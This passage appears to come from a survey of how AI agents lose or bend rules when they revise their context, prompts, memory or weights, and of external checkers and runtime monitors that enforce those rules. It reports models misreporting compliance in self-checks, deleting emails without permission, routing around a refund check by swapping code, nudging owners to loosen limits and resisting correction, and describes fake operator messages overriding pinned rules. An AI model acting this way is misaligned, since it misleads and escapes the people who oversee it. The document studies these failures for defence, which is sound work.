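Pinning the rule failed when a later message appeared to have the authority to change it. Chen added to the recent conversation a fake operator message worded as a replacement for the pinned policies, and violations rose from 0% to 17%. Labelling the pinned rule as one that no conversation could override lowered the rate only to 10%. The pinned rule and the fake message reach the model as text in the same context, and the model can't reliably tell which one the operator wrote. Chen proposes a separate channel for the operator's instructions, outside the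 text that the model reads.

Pinning also works only if someone can quote the rule. R1 fits in a sentence, but a brand's voice may exist mainly in years of past advertisements. R4 is hard to pin for a different reason. The agent adds to the list of promises as it works, so the harness must recognize each new promise and copy it before the next compaction.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Context Compaction*, tested a tool for a similar job, which picks out a user's standing instructions, stores them apart from the summary, and adds them back. The tool preserved over 90% of the instructions, whereas ordinary compaction preserved 17% on average. Most of the summarizers in that comparison were small open models, but GPT-5.4-mini, a commercial model, also kept anywhere from 6.7% to 98%, depending on the setting. Even with the separate tool, the retailer could lose up to one promise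 in ten.

Wang and colleagues also found that restating a rule does not always make an agent follow it again. They asked an agent running on the open model gpt-oss-120b to suggest emails for deletion, and told it not to act until the user said so. In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before compaction. Afterwards it deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions, and in 28 of those the summary had omitted the instruction. When the user's next message repeated the instruction, the agent still deleted emails in 13 sessions. In the session they illustrate, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to carrying them out, so a restated rule would contradict the task described in the summary.

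### Drafts: the rule stays in view and gives way

An agent can also break a rule while revising a draft, even when the rule is still in context. If the retailer asks its agent twice to make a coat's description more persuasive, "water-resistant" may become "keeps you dry in any weather" despite the instruction not to mislead customers.

*Constraint Adherence Under Iterative Pressure in Multi-Turn LLM Ideation* (Kruthof, 2026) introduces DriftBench, which tests this situation with research proposals. Each of its 38 briefs sets an objective, five to eight hard constraints, and a few banned moves. In the main condition, the model writes a proposal, and over the next four turns the user asks it to make the proposal more novel, strengthen the design or add a component. In the sixth turn, the user asks for the final version. For comparison, other runs stop after one proposal, replace the requests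 with "Continue", or add two pauses in which the model goes back over the brief. Kruthof scored 2,116 runs by seven models.

To check whether the models had forgotten the constraints, the software copied the conversation after each of the first five turns and asked the copy to restate the brief. The answers were kept out of the main conversation so that they could not act as reminders. After Kruthof corrected for answers cut short by a length limit, every model could restate the brief accurately in every run under pressure, but the final proposals often departed from it. With Claude Opus 4.6 as judge, GPT-5.4 fell short on at least one constraint in 7.9% of these runs and Llama-3.3-70B in 93.4%. Four of the seven models did so in more than half of their runs. A second judge model gave higher rates for every model but agreed that pressure reduced adherence.

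Most of these failures were mild. The Opus judge classed about 91% of them as stretching a constraint, and the average share of constraints not fully met ranged from 2.6% to 15.2% across models. Human raters were stricter than the judge. They found an outright violation in 7.7% of the single proposals they read and in 36.6% of those written under pressure.

Kruthof had the judge score every turn for two of the models. Gemini Flash-Lite missed a constraint in 42.1% of first drafts, 78.9% of drafts after one request for improvement, and 86.8% by the fifth turn. GPT-5.4's rate barely changed, so the choice of model made a large difference. Limiting the number of revisions would have protected Flash-Lite very little, because most of the increase came with the first one.

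Reminders helped only some models. With the two pauses, the failure rate fell from 55.4% to 36.0% for Qwen3-235B, but only from 93.4% to 92.1% for Llama. The instructions also asked each model to finish with a checklist of the constraints, but these self-checks did not help. Among five commercial models, Kruthof found 229 cases in which the checklist mentioned a constraint that the proposal had stretched or violated. The models marked the constraint as satisfied in 223 of these cases and as broken in none. The retailer should not take an agent's statement that its copy complies with R5 as evidence that it does.

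The type of rule also seemed to matter. Models failed to satisfy 2.5% of prohibitions but 19.8% of limits on resources, according to labels that a language model assigned. If this carries over to marketing, "never mention a competitor" is safer in a prompt than "keep the campaign within its discount budget". But the models worked on research proposals rather than product descriptions, and for only six turns, fewer than an agent that works every day would take. The models also date from early 2026 or earlier.

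Even exact feedback on rule violations does not ensure that a model will fix them. *Exact Feedback Is Not Control* (Jiang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 19 models on short texts with rules that a program can check exactly, such as a word count, a required word in a certain position, or a list of forbidden words. After each draft, the program reported every remaining violation, and the model had up to eight revisions to fix them all. Average success rates ranged from 17.4% for the smallest model to 99.8% for GPT-5.6 Sol. Claude Opus 5, released in July 2026, reached 99.0%.

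The weaker models often returned to earlier drafts. Depending on the type of rule, 79% to 90% of failed runs contained an exact repeat of one. For two of these models, Jiang and colleagues deleted the earlier conversation from runs that had started repeating, keeping the current draft and the feedback. This made the next draft much more likely to be new, but the final success rate rose by only 10.8 points for one model and 5.0 for the other.

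These results are the most recent evidence on drafts, and they are encouraging for rules with an exact test. If the law requires a particular sentence in every cancellation email, a strong model will almost certainly add it when told it is missing. The results do not contradict DriftBench, because nothing in the test rewarded the model for breaking a rule. They also do not help much with R5, because a program can report every surplus word but not every misleading phrase.

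Repeated revision does not by itself damage a text. In *Do Language Models Converge to Themselves?*, Wu, Xu and colleagues (2026) had GPT-5.5 revise 50 scientific abstracts ten times each, with instructions each time to improve the writing and preserve all claims, methods, results and numbers. After a few rounds, only small details changed. A judge model examined ten of the abstracts and found the meaning intact in all of them. Ten is a small sample, but the contrast with DriftBench is informative because Wu and colleagues repeated the constraint with every request and never asked for anything that conflicted with it.

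### Prompts: rules disappear as the agent tidies up

An agent that rewrites its own prompt can lose a rule for all later conversations in a single edit. Stroganov (2026), in *When LLMs Modify Themselves*, gave six models the tools to edit their own system prompts, try out each draft in test conversations, and either adopt it or stop. Depending on the run, the model was asked to create a better version of itself, asked to make itself happier, or given no goal. Each combination of model and instruction ran three times, for 54 runs.

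Claude Opus 4.5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 always stopped revising on their own, after about three versions on average. GPT-4o stopped in only one of nine runs, and when Stroganov extended one of the others, it was still making changes at version 101. In 22 of the 54 runs, a later prompt dropped all the words an earlier one had used for at least one of four themes: honesty, helpfulness, safety and uncertainty.

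The words disappeared in two ways. The Claude models shortened their prompts. In one run, Sonnet went from 269 words to 8. It removed its operating instructions, reasoning that values produce behaviour and directions for applying them are unnecessary. That reasoning may be sound for honesty, which the model learned in training, but it fails for R1, because no general value implies a limit of 200 euros. GPT-4o and Gemini 3 Pro instead kept replacing old terms with new ones. GPT-4o's prompt stayed between 200 and 300 words in its longest run, but when the goal was improvement, about 30% of the distinct words in each version were typically new.

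Many of these edits brought no benefit. Stroganov sampled changes from the improvement runs and had a judge blindly compare answers written under the old and new prompts. For GPT-4o, the judge could not reliably tell the answers apart in any of 20 comparisons. For GPT-5.1, it preferred the old prompt in 8 of 18 comparisons and the new one in 3. Claude Opus did better, with the new prompt preferred in 7 of 10, although most of the Claude models' gains came from the first change. In 631 notes and explanations, no model mentioned that an apparent improvement might be due to chance. An agent could therefore delete a working rule in an edit it wrongly believed was an improvement.

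Stroganov's runs began with an empty prompt, so they do not measure how often a model deletes a rule its operator wrote. An explicit instruction to keep certain lines might prevent most losses. Counting words is also a weak measure of conduct, since a model can remain honest when the word "honesty" no longer appears in its prompt. The six models date from mid-2024 to late 2025, and the differences among them suggest that newer ones may behave differently again. LinkedIn's filter on candidate prompts is meant to catch this kind of loss before a prompt is deployed.

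### Memory, skills and weights

When an agent condenses its notes, the main danger is that it will change their meaning by rewording them, as with the customer's claim that became a skill for paying full refunds. The agent can also record an approval that was never confirmed. If a customer writes, "Your manager told my sister that you'd approve my 350-euro refund", and the agent stores this as "Manager approved 350-euro refund", it could rely on the note in a later conversation and break R1 while appearing to follow it.

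*When Memory Becomes Authority* (2026) measures this effect with pairs of histories that contain the same claim from different sources, only one of which could authorize an action. After the memory system processes the unauthorized version, the test records whether the stored note omits the claim, keeps the limits on its use, or implies permissions the source never gave. A separate test gives an agent a prepared note and varies only its wording and labels, which isolates how the rewording affects what the agent does next.

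Shah and Kathrotia report that notes gained authority in this way in 48 of 49 combinations of memory system and model. This shows how widespread the problem is, but not how often it happens within any one system. Storing a label with each note to record its authority eliminated the resulting unauthorized actions. The retailer could similarly label each note as a customer's claim, a staff decision or an entry from the order database, provided that the agent cannot change the label when it rewrites the note.

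Compaction can create the same confusion without any action by a customer. *Prune the Summary, Not the History* notes that a summarizer may write its own plan into the summary, and the agent then cannot distinguish that plan from an established fact. For example, "Next step: refund 150 euros" might be a decision by the retailer's staff or a guess by the summarizer.

Retraining affects rules differently, because a model's weights contain no sentence that anyone could delete or restore. *Your Agent May Misevolve* (2025) compared models before and after they trained on data they had generated. The tests measured how often each model responded safely or refused harmful requests, including requests for malicious code. Safety declined in all of these models. In a further test that tracked models throughout training, their safety kept falling as training continued.

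In Chen's results, norms that models had learned in training mostly held after compaction, because the models didn't need to read them in their context. But this protection weakens if self-training erodes those norms, and an agent that revises both its context and its weights can then lose the trained norms as well as the written rules.

The 2025 results concern general safety, though, and a model could refuse every request for malicious code and still overpay a refund. They also predate the models of 2026 and do not cover retraining under human approval, like Keeta's. Keeta's failure rate measured service quality, so its fall does not show whether the model still refuses what it refused before. To check whether retraining has weakened R1, the retailer would have to give the old and new versions the same difficult refund requests and compare what they pay.

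## Keeping the rule where the agent cannot change it

The retailer could move R1 out of the text that the agent revises and into a program that checks every payment. This helps only if the agent can't revise the program either. The argument for putting the checker out of reach runs as follows:

1. If the agent can write to the place that holds a rule, some sequence of revisions changes the rule.
2. If the agent can write to the program that checks the rule, some sequence of revisions changes the program.
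3. A rule that must hold whatever the agent revises therefore needs a checker that the agent can't write to.

### What the argument proves

*Self-Referential Introspection in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Yuan and Zhang, 2026) formally analyzes a program that reads its own source code, simulates itself for a limited number of steps, scores the result with an evaluator, and outputs a modified version of itself, which runs next. Kleene's second recursion theorem guarantees that such programs exist. The paper proves that a finite chain of revisions can lead from such a program to any other source code. Its corollary, "No internal hard invariants", is that some chain rewrites whatever part of the source holds a safety rule, and some chain rewrites the evaluator, which is also part of the source.

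Their proof includes a way to replace the part of the program doing the revising. Suppose R1's check is a function in the refund workflow, which the agent may edit. The agent saves a new refund function, without the check, as an unused file. It then changes the setting that determines which function the harness runs, and deletes the old function. None of these edits pays out any money, so a check applied only to payments would not detect them.

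The corollary assumes that the program can read and rewrite all of its source. It shows that the program could delete the rule, not that it is likely to. The proof uses an evaluator that accepts every change, and a program with a stricter evaluator might never follow the chains that delete the rule. The evaluator affects which path the program takes, as Zhang and colleagues accept, but it doesn't reduce what the program could reach in principle. The researchers do not claim that current language models meet the formal conditions, since a model can't read all its own weights while it runs.

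If the agent may edit a file that contains the 200-euro limit, it can change the limit with one edit. It is harder to identify everything the agent can write to, because access can be indirect. An agent with no access to the checker's code may still be able to edit the script that installs new versions of it. The checker's data need protection too. R1 depends on the total already refunded and on the approval record, so an agent that can alter either one can break the rule without changing the checker. If the agent can split one order into two, each half gets its own 200-euro limit.

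Zhang and colleagues describe human and institutional oversight as the only natural boundary currently available. Their corollary is less restrictive and also allows an external runtime or hardware. A payment service that runs under an account the agent can't use is one such boundary, and it works without anyone present. People are needed mainly to decide when the rule or the checker should change.

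### Whether self-revision must erode safety

*The Devil Behind Moltbook* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) argues more broadly that a society of agents cannot combine continuous self-evolution, complete isolation from outside correction, and unchanging safety. The paper calls this the self-evolution trilemma.

Let $\pi^*$ be the ideal distribution of outputs by human safety standards, and $\Theta_t$ the agents' parameters after round $t$. The system is isolated if, once $\Theta_t$ is known, the next state does not depend on $\pi^*$. It follows that

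$$I(\pi^*; \Theta_{t+1}) \le I(\pi^*; \Theta_t),$$

where $I$ measures how much information the parameters carry about the standard. An isolated system can't gain such information, but the inequality allows it to keep what it has, so this step alone does not prove that safety declines.

The argument for decline is based on sampling. In each round the agents retrain on $N$ of their own outputs. If a behaviour makes up a share $p$ of those outputs, the training set contains no example of it with probability $(1-p)^N$. A model that declines an oversized refund once in 10,000 outputs has about a 90% chance of producing no such example in a training set of 1,000. Wang and colleagues then assume that a behaviour becomes rarer still if the training set contains no examples of it or of anything close to it. This assumption is plausible, but the result depends on it, so "impossible" is too strong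 a word.

The experiments tested two systems built on Qwen3-8B, a small open model, over 20 rounds. In the first, one agent set questions, another answered them, and both retrained on the results. The average harmfulness of this system's answers to adversarial requests rose from 3.6 to 4.1 on a five-point scale, and it became less truthful. The second system, which stored summaries of conversations between agents, lost resistance to attack more slowly but truthfulness faster. A starting score of 3.6 is already poor, so the tests do not show how fast a well-protected model would decline.

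A business agent that people supervise is not isolated. LinkedIn tests its candidate prompts against rules from outside the agent, and Decagon's customers review each edit. Wang and colleagues propose an external verifier, either a set of fixed rules or a human reviewer, as a way out of the trilemma. But an agent can receive a lot of outside information and still learn nothing about a particular rule. If the retailer's agent learns only from satisfaction scores, it gets customer feedback every day, but few customers will complain that a refund was too large. That agent is close to isolated with respect to R1, so the retailer also has to report breaches of R1 to it.

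Like retraining, this kind of drift threatens R5 but not R1, as long as code outside the model decides which refunds go out. As a remedy, Wang and colleagues suggest that agents might periodically delete their oldest memories, but this could break R4 because those memories could include promises the retailer has yet to keep.

### Would an agent keep a rule that it values?

An agent that cared about R1 would seem to have no reason to remove it, and then the retailer could do without an external checker. Everitt, Filan and colleagues (2016), in *Self-Modification of Policy and Utility Function in Rational Agents*, work out when this is true. In their model, the agent chooses at each step both an ordinary action and the policy that will choose its next action. It values a choice $a_t$, made after history $h$, at

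$$Q_t(h a_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[u_t + \gamma V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}\right].$$

Here $u_t$ is the agent's present utility function, which scores what happens, $\gamma$ is a discount factor between 0 and 1, and $V_t^{\pi_{t+1}}$ is the value of the future under the new policy $\pi_{t+1}$. The agent also scores that future by $u_t$. Everitt and colleagues prove that if the agent's first policy is optimal by this measure, every policy it later adopts will also act optimally by the original utility function. *Model-based Utility Functions* (2011) contains an earlier result for agents that modify themselves only when they strictly gain by it.

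Such an agent would predict that deleting R1 leads to excessive refunds, score those refunds badly, and leave the rule alone. The protection disappears if the agent judges the future by whatever utility function it will have then, because it can do best by adopting one that gives every outcome the highest score. It also disappears if the agent ignores how a revision will change its later actions, because it is then indifferent between revisions and may damage itself by accident. The models in Stroganov's study that dropped working instructions while tidying their prompts look more like this second case than like the agent in the theorem.

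The theorem also requires perfect choices. Tětek, Sklenka and Gavenčiak (2020), in *Performance of Bounded-Rational Agents With the Ability to Self-Modify*, let each decision fall short of the best one by up to $\varepsilon$. After $t$ steps of possible self-modification, the worst-case loss is of the order of

$$\min\left(\frac{\varepsilon}{\gamma^{t-1}},\ \frac{1}{1-\gamma}\right).$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.01$ and $\gamma = 0.9$, the loss starts at 0.01, grows tenfold about every 22 steps, and reaches 10, the most the agent could ever earn, by step 67. The loss grows because discounting makes harm in the far future count for so little today that a revision causing it still falls within the permitted error. An agent that chooses perfectly but has an error in its knowledge, such as a slightly wrong utility function, loses a fixed amount that does not grow with time. Tětek and colleagues assume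 unlimited self-modification and nobody to correct the agent, so their bound describes a danger of unsupervised agents and does not predict the losses of the retailer's agent.

Everitt and colleagues point out two further problems that apply even to a perfect agent. First, their theorem does not rule out an agent tampering with what it observes. An agent whose goal is to keep recorded refunds below 200 euros could alter the record. Second, an agent that preserves its utility function will resist its designers' attempts to correct it. If the agent valued the 200-euro limit for its own sake, it would oppose a change to 250. The retailer would do better with an agent that values obeying whatever limit the owner has set, but that agent has to look the limit up somewhere, so the retailer still has to protect a record from the agent's edits.

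### How far trained values carry over

Developers instil values by training, so the reliability of those values has to be tested. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) tested Claude models in scenarios where a model could reach its goal by blackmail, sabotage or framing someone for a crime. They first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples of an assistant declining to misbehave in very similar situations, but the rate of misconduct fell only from 22% to 15%. When the examples also included good ethical reasoning, the rate fell to about 3%, and with more data to about 1%.

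Training on examples less like the test, in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, produced the same improvement with one twenty-eighth of the data. The resulting model also did better on a separate, broader assessment of its conduct. Training directly on cases like the test did not improve results on the held-out audits, so the developers would have seen a better test score without a comparable improvement elsewhere. Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic trained on such cases, had a blackmail rate near zero, but it still misbehaved in situations far from its training much more often than Claude Opus 4.5 or the Claude 4.6 models.

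Kutasov and colleagues also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, and on stories about well-behaved AIs. This cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. The gains from such documents lasted through later reinforcement learning, which is encouraging for an agent that keeps revising its weights. But Anthropic chose that later training, and an agent that retrains itself on customer ratings might fare worse.

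Training therefore makes misconduct rarer but doesn't rule it out, and an invariant has to hold every time. Training might still make the retailer's agent less inclined to look for ways around the checker, such as issuing a large discount code when it can't pay a refund. That is valuable because the retailer can't be sure it has listed every way around a rule.

### Building the boundary

The retailer can start by separating write permissions. The agent's account can write to its drafts, memory, prompts, skills and workflow code, but can only read the rules. The rules, refund totals, approvals, checker and installation scripts belong to accounts that the agent can't use. The payment system accepts instructions only from the checker, so an agent that rewrites its workflow to skip the check cannot pay.

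*Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted* (Li, Ma and colleagues, 2026) proposes storing each rule as a signed record. The record contains a fingerprint of the rule's text, the test that a program runs, the rule's scope and priority, an expiry time and a version number. If someone changes 200 to 2,000 in the rule's text, the signature no longer matches. An old version remains correctly signed after the owner replaces it, so before every critical action the system also compares the rules an agent is relying on with those now in force, and blocks the action if they differ.

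In Li and colleagues' procedure, an action must satisfy every active rule, so if R1 expired and left the active set, the agent could refund any amount. The retailer should block refunds when no valid version of R1 exists.

*Behavioral Governance for Autonomous AI Agents*, by Kaul, Lan and Gupta (2026), two of whom work at eBay, describes AgentBound, a design that treats the agent as untrusted and sends every consequential action through an external checkpoint. The checkpoint evaluates each action against the current version of the owner's signed rules, the agent's access rights, and a description of what the action does on the receiving site, then applies the strictest of the three verdicts. A manager's approval can thus satisfy the owner's rule but can't raise a cap in the agent's payment permissions. The system then issues a signed receipt that names the versions it used, so an auditor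 can repeat the decision later. Gao and colleagues also recommend an unalterable log of the agent's changes to itself. With both records, the retailer could tell whether the agent's conduct changed because of a self-revision or an amendment to the rule.

These designs offer conditional guarantees. Li and colleagues show that any critical action that occurs has satisfied the rules in force, provided nobody can forge signatures, every such action goes through the check, and each rule's test correctly covers the action's effects. Kaul and colleagues likewise assume that the signing keys are safe and that the check finishes before the action begins.

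A working prototype shows how easily a system can miss one of these conditions. *ToolContractGate* (Gupta, 2026) describes a program that compares tool calls with approved contracts. In a small test, it flagged all 35 unsafe cases, but three received only a warning, which lets the call proceed. The program verifies the fingerprints of the approved files only when it starts. When someone edited a file afterwards, the program's decisions stayed the same until a restart. Similarly, a refund checker that loaded R1 each morning would enforce an outdated limit for the rest of the day after an amendment. Gupta's program also only returns a decision and relies on the calling software to obey it. It sends even a refusal as a successful web response, so software that checks only the response code would go ahead with the call.

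### Raising R1's limit from 200 to 250 euros

Suppose R1 is at version 4, with a limit of 200 euros. The agent notices that staff approve nearly every request for a total between 200 and 250 euros, and that customers wait two days for an answer. It drafts version 5 with a limit of 250 euros and attaches the cases. The draft has no effect because it is unsigned and sits in a folder that the checker never reads.

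The head of finance, who owns R1, compares the cases with the payment records and decides that the new limit should apply from Monday at 9:00. She signs version 5, and a script that the agent cannot access publishes it.

| Item | What the agent may do | What only the owner may do |
|---|---|---|
| The limit | Propose 250 euros and supply evidence | Sign the version that contains it |
| Start date and orders covered | Suggest them | Fix them in the signed version |
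| An approval for one refund | Request it | Record it, or name the staff who may |
| The checker's code | Report a fault | Authorize a new release |
| The explanation of R1 in the agent's prompt | Reword it | Decide what the rule means |

For example, a retailer has already refunded 180 euros on an order, and on Friday the customer asks for another 60, which would bring the total to 240. The checker reads version 4 of the rule and holds the payment for approval. If the customer asks on Monday afternoon instead, the checker reads version 5 and lets the payment through, unless the agent's request still refers to version 4. In that case, the checker rejects the request and the agent has to resubmit it under the current rule. Existing orders need no special treatment because the limit rose, but they would if it fell.

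The agent also needs the new limit. If its prompt still gives the limit as 200 euros, it will ask for unnecessary approvals and keep customers waiting. The harness can prevent this by copying the figure from the signed rule into the prompt. Even then, a retrained model might use the old figure. *Agentic Safety is an Epistemic Property, Not a Behavioral One* (Wang et al.) describes a learner that gradually gives less weight to human correction while its task performance stays high. The retailer can check for use of the old limit by giving the agent a 230-euro case after the amendment and seeing if it asks for approval.

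Only the owner's signature can now legitimately loosen R1, but the agent can influence the owner. An agent that gets better ratings for generous refunds benefits each time the limit rises. It could propose a limit of 250 euros this spring and 300 in the autumn, supporting each proposal with accurate but favourable cases. A busy owner may well sign, as the high approval rates at Decagon's customers suggest. Someone other than the agent should therefore select the evidence and include the refunds that staff refused.

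## Runtime monitors: blocking a forbidden action before it happens

The program that checks the retailer's refunds is a runtime monitor, a component that inspects each action the agent proposes and can block or alter it. Keeping the monitor out of the agent's reach protects the monitor but doesn't determine which rules it can enforce. In 2000, Schneider worked out which rules a monitor can enforce if it can only stop the program when it is about to break one. Firewalls and most operating-system access controls work this way.

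### Which rules a monitor can enforce

A monitor of this type can base its decision only on the run so far and the next step, not on what the program will do later or would have done for another customer. Schneider derives three conditions from this limit. Let $\hat P(\sigma)$ be the monitor's test on a run $\sigma$, and let $\sigma_i$ be the first $i$ steps of that run.

- The monitor follows one run at a time, so the rule must judge each run on its own. A set of runs $\Pi$ obeys the rule exactly when $\hat P(\sigma)$ is true for every $\sigma$ in $\Pi$.
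- The program might halt at any moment. If a finite run $\tau$ fails the test, the monitor has to stop it there, even if a later step would have put things right. So $\neg\hat P(\tau) \Rightarrow \forall\sigma: \neg\hat P(\tau\sigma)$.
- The monitor must reject a bad run at some definite moment, so $\neg\hat P(\sigma) \Rightarrow \exists i: \neg\hat P(\sigma_i)$.

If a run breaks the rule, then by the last condition some finite beginning of it already fails, and by the second-to-last condition every continuation of that beginning fails too. A rule with this feature is by definition a safety property, so a monitor that can only stop the program can enforce only safety properties.

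A runtime monitor cannot enforce "reimburse the customer eventually" because it is not a safety property. Suppose the customer has cancelled and the agent has not yet paid. If the monitor rejects this run, it also rules out the run in which the agent pays tomorrow, which the rule allows. If it accepts every finite run without payment, it never rejects an agent that never pays.

R3, the rule about equal offers, cannot be checked by judging each run alone. The retailer can enforce part of it by treating the log of all conversations as a single run. The monitor then blocks any offer that differs from one already made to a customer with the same relevant facts. This compares only customers who have written in, and few complaints match exactly. It also forces later offers in matching cases to repeat the first, even if the first was not sensible.

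The retailer could instead enforce a stricter rule that implies the one it wants. Schneider notes that monitors said to prevent information leaks work this way, because the absence of a leak is not itself a safety property. Stricter rules also restrict the agent more, and at the extreme, a monitor that blocks every action enforces every safety property but makes the agent useless. For R3, the retailer could require every discount to match a fixed table based only on the item's price and the type of damage. A monitor can check that within one conversation, and no protected trait can affect the result directly. But the monitor would also block lawful offers, such as a larger discount for a customer whose coat has torn twice, and the agent could no longer experiment with discounts.

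### An automaton for R1

Schneider describes these monitors as security automata, which have a set of states, a starting state, and rules for moving between states as they read each proposed step. If no rule covers a step from the current state, the monitor blocks it. His first example bars a program from sending messages once it has read a file, and needs only two states, "no file read yet" and "file read".

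For R1, the state of each order consists of $T$ and $A$, the refund total and approval flag from the earlier proof. Two moves are enough:

$$\mathrm{pay}(x)\ \text{ if }\ T + x \le 200 \ \text{ or }\ A: \quad T := T + x$$

$$\mathrm{approve}: \quad A := \text{true}$$

Suppose the agent refunds 150 euros for a torn coat and then tries to refund 80 euros for a scarf in the same order.

| Step | Event | Test | Result | State afterwards |
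|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Agent proposes a refund of 150 euros | 0 + 150 ≤ 200 | Paid | T = 150, no approval |
| 2 | Agent proposes a refund of 80 euros | 150 + 80 > 200, no approval | Blocked | T = 150, no approval |
| 3 | Manager records an approval | None | Recorded | T = 150, approved |
| 4 | Agent proposes the 80 euros again | Approval on record | Paid | T = 230, approved |

In Schneider's strict model, the monitor would shut the agent down at step 2. He adds that monitors can enforce the same rules if they instead report the failed attempt and let the program try something else. The automaton is small. If nobody can withdraw an approval, each order needs 20,001 states for the totals from 0 to 200 euros in cents, plus one state for "approved".

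That last state shows a gap in R1 as the retailer wrote it. Once the manager has approved the 80 euros, the automaton would also allow a refund of 5,000, because the rule requires only that an approval exists. If the retailer wants approvals to have limits, each one should record a maximum total $L$, and the test should become $T + x \le \max(200, L)$.

### Events that a monitor can observe but not stop

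Not every safety property is enforceable, even in theory. Schneider's example is the rule, mentioned earlier, that sets a maximum wait for a computer resource. The monitor can halt the program, but time passes anyway. If the limit were counted in program steps instead of seconds, halting the program would prevent a violation.

Basin, Jugé and colleagues (2012), in *Enforceable Security Policies Revisited*, turned this observation into a general test. They divide events into controllable ones, which the monitor can prevent, and events that it can only observe, such as the tick of a clock. A rule is enforceable only if every violation can be traced to a controllable event. They compare two rules:

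- After a failed login, nobody may log in for three time units. The monitor can enforce this by blocking logins until enough ticks have passed.
- Every request must lead to a delivery within three time units. After a request and three ticks, the monitor must accept the run, because the delivery could still come. The fourth tick then breaks the rule, and the monitor can't refuse a tick.

R2 has the same form as the delivery rule. The customer's cancellation on 10 March corresponds to the request, and the repayment corresponds to the delivery. The tick that breaks the rule is midnight at the end of 24 March, so the monitor has no action to block. The retailer could enforce a different rule, that the agent may not answer other customers while a repayment is overdue by its own internal schedule. That would add pressure to repay the customer but would not guarantee repayment. Schneider similarly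 points out that a seller whose automaton permits only delivery once a customer has paid can still keep the money and do nothing.

Basin and colleagues show that a program can decide in advance whether a monitor could enforce a rule that a finite automaton can express, although this can take a great deal of computation. The retailer can usually decide by hand, by asking which event completes a breach of the rule and whether the monitor can prevent that event.

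### Monitors that add or hold back actions

A monitor can enforce more rules if it can do more than stop the agent. In *Enforcing Non-safety Security Policies with Program Monitors*, Ligatti, Bauer and Walker (2005) analyse edit automata, which can suppress an action the program attempts or insert one on its behalf. They require the monitor to be sound, meaning that whatever gets through obeys the rule, and transparent, meaning that runs which already obeyed the rule are unchanged.

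Suppose the retailer requires every refund to be followed by a written confirmation. A refund alone breaks this rule, but a later confirmation satisfies it, so the rule is not a safety property. A monitor that can only stop the agent would have to block the refund before it was clear whether a confirmation would follow. An edit automaton holds the refund back, tells the agent that the refund has gone through, waits for the agent to propose the confirmation, and then releases both. Databases handle transactions similarly.

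Ligatti and colleagues prove that this technique enforces every renewal property that a program can check and that an empty run satisfies. An endless run satisfies a renewal property exactly when infinitely many of its finite beginnings do. Renewal properties include all safety properties, some liveness properties, and some properties that are neither.

The method requires the monitor to simulate an action's result without performing the action. Ligatti and colleagues point out that this is impossible when the program needs a reply to an email, since the monitor can't obtain the reply without sending the email. A language-model agent that reads a simulated "refund paid" result may also tell the customer so in its next message, and the statement is false if the monitor later drops the refund.

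Insertion is more useful to the retailer than pretence because it offers a way to keep R2. A monitor with access to the payment system could check every open withdrawal on day 11 and pay any that the agent had left unpaid. It would need a record of the amount, the customer's account and whether the coat had come back, as well as the authority to pay. Ligatti and colleagues list missing credentials as one reason a monitor may be unable to insert an action. The inserted payment must also pass R1's test, so a 350-euro coat still needs a manager's approval before the deadline.

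### AgentSpec: triggers, checks and responses

Most runtime safeguards for agents act at the tool call, according to *Symbolic Temporal Supervision of LLM Agents Using Contracts* (2026). *AgentSpec* (Wang, Poskitt and Sun, 2025) is an early and widely cited example. Each AgentSpec rule has a trigger, one or more predicates to check, and a response. In the paper's example, a proposed bank transfer triggers the rule, and the predicate tests whether the recipient is outside the family. If so, the response is to ask the user.

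The monitor can respond by stopping the task, asking a person, carrying out a prepared action, or telling the model which rule it was about to break and having it plan again. The last option leaves the decision with the model, so it offers no guarantee. For R1, the trigger would be a refund call, and the predicate would test the running total and the approval record. If the monitor asks a person, the retailer would have to send the question to a manager, because the "user" in its conversations is the customer who wants the refund.

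Wang and colleagues tested hand-written rules on RedCode-Exec, a set of 750 instructions that ask a coding agent to run risky programs in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases, and the rules flagged 333 (79%). Leaving out two categories in which the agent's programs did not contain the requested flaw raises the share to 91%, in line with the paper's headline figure of over 90%. The rules flagged all 26 attempts to fetch data from a risky website but only 3 of 25 programs in the category for side-channel weaknesses, which leak secrets indirectly, for example through timing. Human reviewers then let 58 flagged programs run that they judged harmless.

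In tests with a simulated household robot, the agent carried out up to 79% of the dangerous instructions in a category without rules, and none with them. With the rules, its success on safe tasks fell from 58.6% to 54.3%. Evaluating the predicates took 1 to 3 milliseconds, while an average run took 10 to 25 seconds. If the check involves asking a person, a refund could wait days for an answer.

### Agent-C: checking the order of actions

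Some rules concern the order of actions, such as identifying a customer before opening an order. *Enforcing Temporal Constraints for LLM Agents* (Kamath, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) presents Agent-C, a monitor for such rules. Its language has terms such as "before" and "after", and rules can depend on facts in the database. In the retail example, a refund must go to the original payment method or to a gift card, so the monitor looks up which method the customer used.

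Agent-C translates each rule into first-order logic. Written this way, a version of R1 would state that for every time $t$,

$$\mathrm{refund}_t \wedge \mathrm{overLimit}_t \ \Rightarrow\ \exists\, t' < t:\ \mathrm{approval}_{t'},$$

with both events concerning the same order. The check then takes four steps:

1. The model starts to write a tool call, and Agent-C reads the function name and the arguments.
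2. Agent-C looks up any facts that the rules mention, such as the owner of the order.
3. It adds the proposed call to the trace and asks Z3, a program that tests whether logical formulas can all be true together, whether any continuation could still satisfy the rules.
4. If one could, the call goes ahead. If none could, Agent-C discards the call and the model tries again, up to a set number of attempts.

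With open models, Agent-C can backtrack during generation and replace only the faulty part of a call. Commercial providers don't expose the probabilities this requires, so with their models Agent-C has to prompt again from the start. With the small open model Qwen3-8B, agents completed 42.1% of retail tasks when Agent-C backtracked and 36.5% when it prompted again.

Kamath and colleagues tested Agent-C on τ-bench, a benchmark of 115 retail tasks and 50 airline tasks in which a language model plays a customer and the agent must follow a written company policy. With Agent-C, conformance was 100% for every model. The table compares Agent-C's results with those of the same agents without a monitor. A task counts as a success only if the agent completed it and followed the policy.

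| Model | Tasks | Conformance without monitor | Success without monitor | Success with Agent-C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
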